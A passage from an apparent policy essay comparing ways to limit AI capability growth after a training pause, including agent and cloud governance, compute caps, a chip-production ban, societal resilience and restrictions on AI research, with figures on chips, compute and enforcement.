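| Agent governance | AI agents carry identifiers, have limited access and follow shared rules when they interact | Some, when the agent uses a service that checks |
| Cloud governance | Cloud companies verify customers and look for signs of misuse | None, unless the user rents chips |

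The case for these rules is strongest for companies. A business that builds a coding agent much better than its base model knows more about that agent than the base model's developer does, so the business is the right one to test it. But Goemans and colleagues admit that it would be hard to pick out the few such businesses that matter from the huge number that build on AI. They also admit that entity governance works poorly for open-weight models, could favour established companies and might become mere paperwork.

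Agent rules reach a little further, because even a privately run agent usually has to use someone else's website. A bank could refuse agents without an identifier, whoever runs them. This would not stop an agent that passes for a human customer, or one that works entirely offline on a piece of software.

Cloud rules matter more for the biggest open models, since many people would rent the chips to run them. Goemans and colleagues consider three kinds of monitoring. Identity checks may conflict with privacy rules. Checking what customers do is difficult when they run their own model on rented chips, and might require better ways to inspect encrypted work. Looking for unusual patterns of computation works only if dangerous use looks unusual, and a $1,500-a-day rental to run Kimi K3 probably doesn't look unusual. The methods would work better together. For example, a sign of dangerous content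 combined with a jump in computing could justify inspecting a customer's records, unless the activity fitted that customer's known business.

Ord also points out that large training runs benefit from having their chips in one place, while inference can be spread over many locations and smaller providers. This spread makes customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls less effective. Ord still wants regulators to give models large inference budgets when testing them, and the European Union's code of practice already makes developers take inference into account. Such tests can help decide whether to release a model, but they can't limit what people do with it afterwards.

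These rules would slow some gains at known companies but would not completely freeze any of those gains. Users of commercial services would face more identity checks, have less privacy, and might pay more. The owner of a closed model can also act directly against misuse. In autumn 2025, Anthropic disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group that had built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code for espionage. No company could have done that if the group had run an open model on its own chips.

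### Capping inference

Aguirre would initially cap the total computation behind an AI system at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which it runs inference at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The speed cap is meant to stop runaway superintelligence, so it is far above what most people could use.

| Hardware at full speed | FLOP per second |
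|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Reporting threshold, about 1,000 H100s | 10¹⁸ |
| Inference cap, about 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ |

At perfect efficiency, a system running at the cap could produce about 480 million Kimi K3 tokens a second. One user's sixteen-chip machine produced 147 tokens a second. The cap would therefore limit only the very largest companies, and only if they connected enormous numbers of chips in one system. It would not affect ordinary users, or criminals who wanted good results on a few tasks.

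The cap on total computation is also loose. Aguirre counts fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any teacher model, going back until a person has significantly changed the material. That would catch someone who split the work among several models. But Composer 2.5 and its base together took around 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the cap, so Cursor could repeat that training many times before reaching it.

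Both caps would also become less effective as methods improve, as would any fixed limit on computation. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the caps in response, and accepts that computation may eventually stop being a useful measure.

Legal liability is meant to cover what the caps miss. Developers and hosts of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be responsible for harm even without proof of fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. This liability would not apply to end users or to models below a compute threshold, which Aguirre sets at no more than a tenth of the caps. If the threshold were exactly a tenth, or 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt, unless his broader way of counting compute raised their totals.

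A cap low enough to limit the use of released models would have to be thousands of times lower than a cap on large training runs. Sixteen H100s are enough for heavy use on a few tasks, and a single gaming card can run a large model slowly. To restrict such use, governments would have to meter or license ordinary computers, which would burden scientists, designers and gamers. The gain would also be small, because users can often make up for a slow machine by waiting longer.

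### Stopping the production of chips

A 2026 proposal would halt the production and sale of new AI chips for large data centres. Its author argues that open models soon match the leading laboratories' models, so safeguards at those laboratories provide only a short delay. Software and ideas spread too easily to control, but an advanced chip factory costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and depends on machines from a single Dutch company. Governments could therefore check a production ban more easily than a limit on training. The author estimates that the ban would cost trillions of dollars, because scientific computing, weather forecasting, medical imaging and finance use the same chips.

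The proposal would do less about existing open models than its author hopes. The author considers small-scale cheating irrelevant because frontier training takes more than 50,000 chips, but DeepSeek used only 512 to train R1-Zero from an existing base model. Those chips would keep working under a production ban, and so would every gaming card. A commenter asked how hard it would be to hide training spread over many sites. The author replied that only the halt in production can be verified, not limits on software or computation.

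A ban on chip production, however, would stop the growth in total inference, unlike an ordinary training pause. How soon the total would begin to shrink depends on how long chips last. Suppose the world's stock had been doubling every year and each chip lasted five years. More than half the chips would be under a year old when the ban began, so only 3 per cent would wear out in the first year, 23 per cent within three years and nearly half within four. Owners would probably keep old chips running longer if they couldn't replace them, which would delay the decline further.

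During those years, users of online AI services would compete for a fixed supply and probably pay more. Someone with a working machine and a downloaded model would notice little change.

Scher and colleagues would allow chip production to continue if inspectors could track every new chip into a monitored data centre. Their draft also lets the leading governments cap yearly output at a level that covers replacements and modest growth. They would stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor, and keep a complete ban in reserve in case tracking failed. Trying tracking before a ban seems better, because tracked chips can keep serving ordinary users while a yearly cap still limits how fast inference can grow.

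### Accepting the remaining growth

If nobody can stop people from improving released models in private, governments could focus on reducing the harm those models cause. Goemans and colleagues call this societal resilience. They see it as a supplement to their other rules, but the argument for it grows stronger as those rules reach fewer users. For example, a laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one regardless of whether the customer used Claude, Kimi or a textbook.

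The US government's AI Action Plan takes this approach by requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screen their orders. The UK AI Security Institute is studying risks such as financial instability caused by many AI agents acting at once. Aguirre proposes a national programme that would use AI to rewrite existing software in forms that people can prove secure. Measures like these cost public money and cause some delays, but ordinary users could keep their models and their privacy.

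Scher and colleagues argue that defence isn't enough. Some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders can eventually win, as they might in software security, attackers may for a time be able to use AI to break into systems faster than people can repair them. Superintelligence might also create kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for.

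That last argument is much weaker when applied to an improved Kimi K3.1 Pro than to superintelligence. A pause would slow the growth of attackers' abilities, and defenders could use stronger closed models to look for weaknesses first. Resilience therefore works better with a training pause than without one. The objection about biological weapons still stands, because DNA screening helps only if most suppliers do it, and vaccines and protective equipment take time to make.

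Resilience would not freeze anything, because every method of improving a released model would remain available. Its benefit would depend on whether people had protected the right things.

### Restricting research

A separate option is to restrict research into better methods, so that even people with plenty of chips would have less to do with them. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here. One reason is that better algorithms would steadily undermine their limits on hardware. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink just as fast:

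| Years into the pause | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |

After three years, inspectors would have to monitor single chips, and later ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An approach quite unlike today's language models might need so few chips that limits on hardware would hardly matter.

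The draft would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A new international office would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate models, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

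It is less clear whether people who improve scaffolds would be breaking the law, for example by finding a much better way to combine Kimi's answers. The list of restricted work mentions training methods, and the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques, such as prompting, that don't change the weights. But according to the drafters' notes, the ban must also cover advances in the algorithms used for inference.

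Even if the restrictions worked, they would only slow the discovery of new methods. People could keep applying those already public, including GRPO, LoRA and thousands of scaffolds. Most users would notice only that their tools improved more slowly. Students and researchers would lose much more, including the right to publish or teach some of their work.

The most serious objection in principle is that this would restrict speech. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have imposed similar restrictions before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and export rules held back private work on cryptography until 1996. But nobody knows whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the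 case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would affect far more people than the nuclear rule.

Restricting research could also hinder safety work. Evaluators have to try to improve a released model to find out how dangerous it might become, and developing a better way to do this might count as restricted research. The office could allow this work under monitoring, but independent researchers would then need permission to check the assumption that free use depends on.

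Scher and colleagues also consider the danger that governments would use the rules to control people, since the draft involves interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. They reply that building superintelligence would be worse, because it could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow powers, international oversight and public reporting as safeguards. Their reply is persuasive if research would otherwise lead to superintelligence, but it is a weak defence of rules that also cover modest improvements to models anyone can download.

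Enforcement depends on how many people could do the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Governments might be able to track a group that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025. Many more people can work on fine-tuning or scaffolds than can design a frontier training run, so a ban would be hardest to enforce on the methods that matter most for released models. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might hide their own programmes.

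Barnett also thinks that restrictions on human researchers would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. Governments would then have to limit inference too, by stopping people from running models to do this research. They could enforce that limit fairly well at Anthropic or OpenAI, where the strongest models run in large, known data centres, but they could do little about someone running an open model at home.
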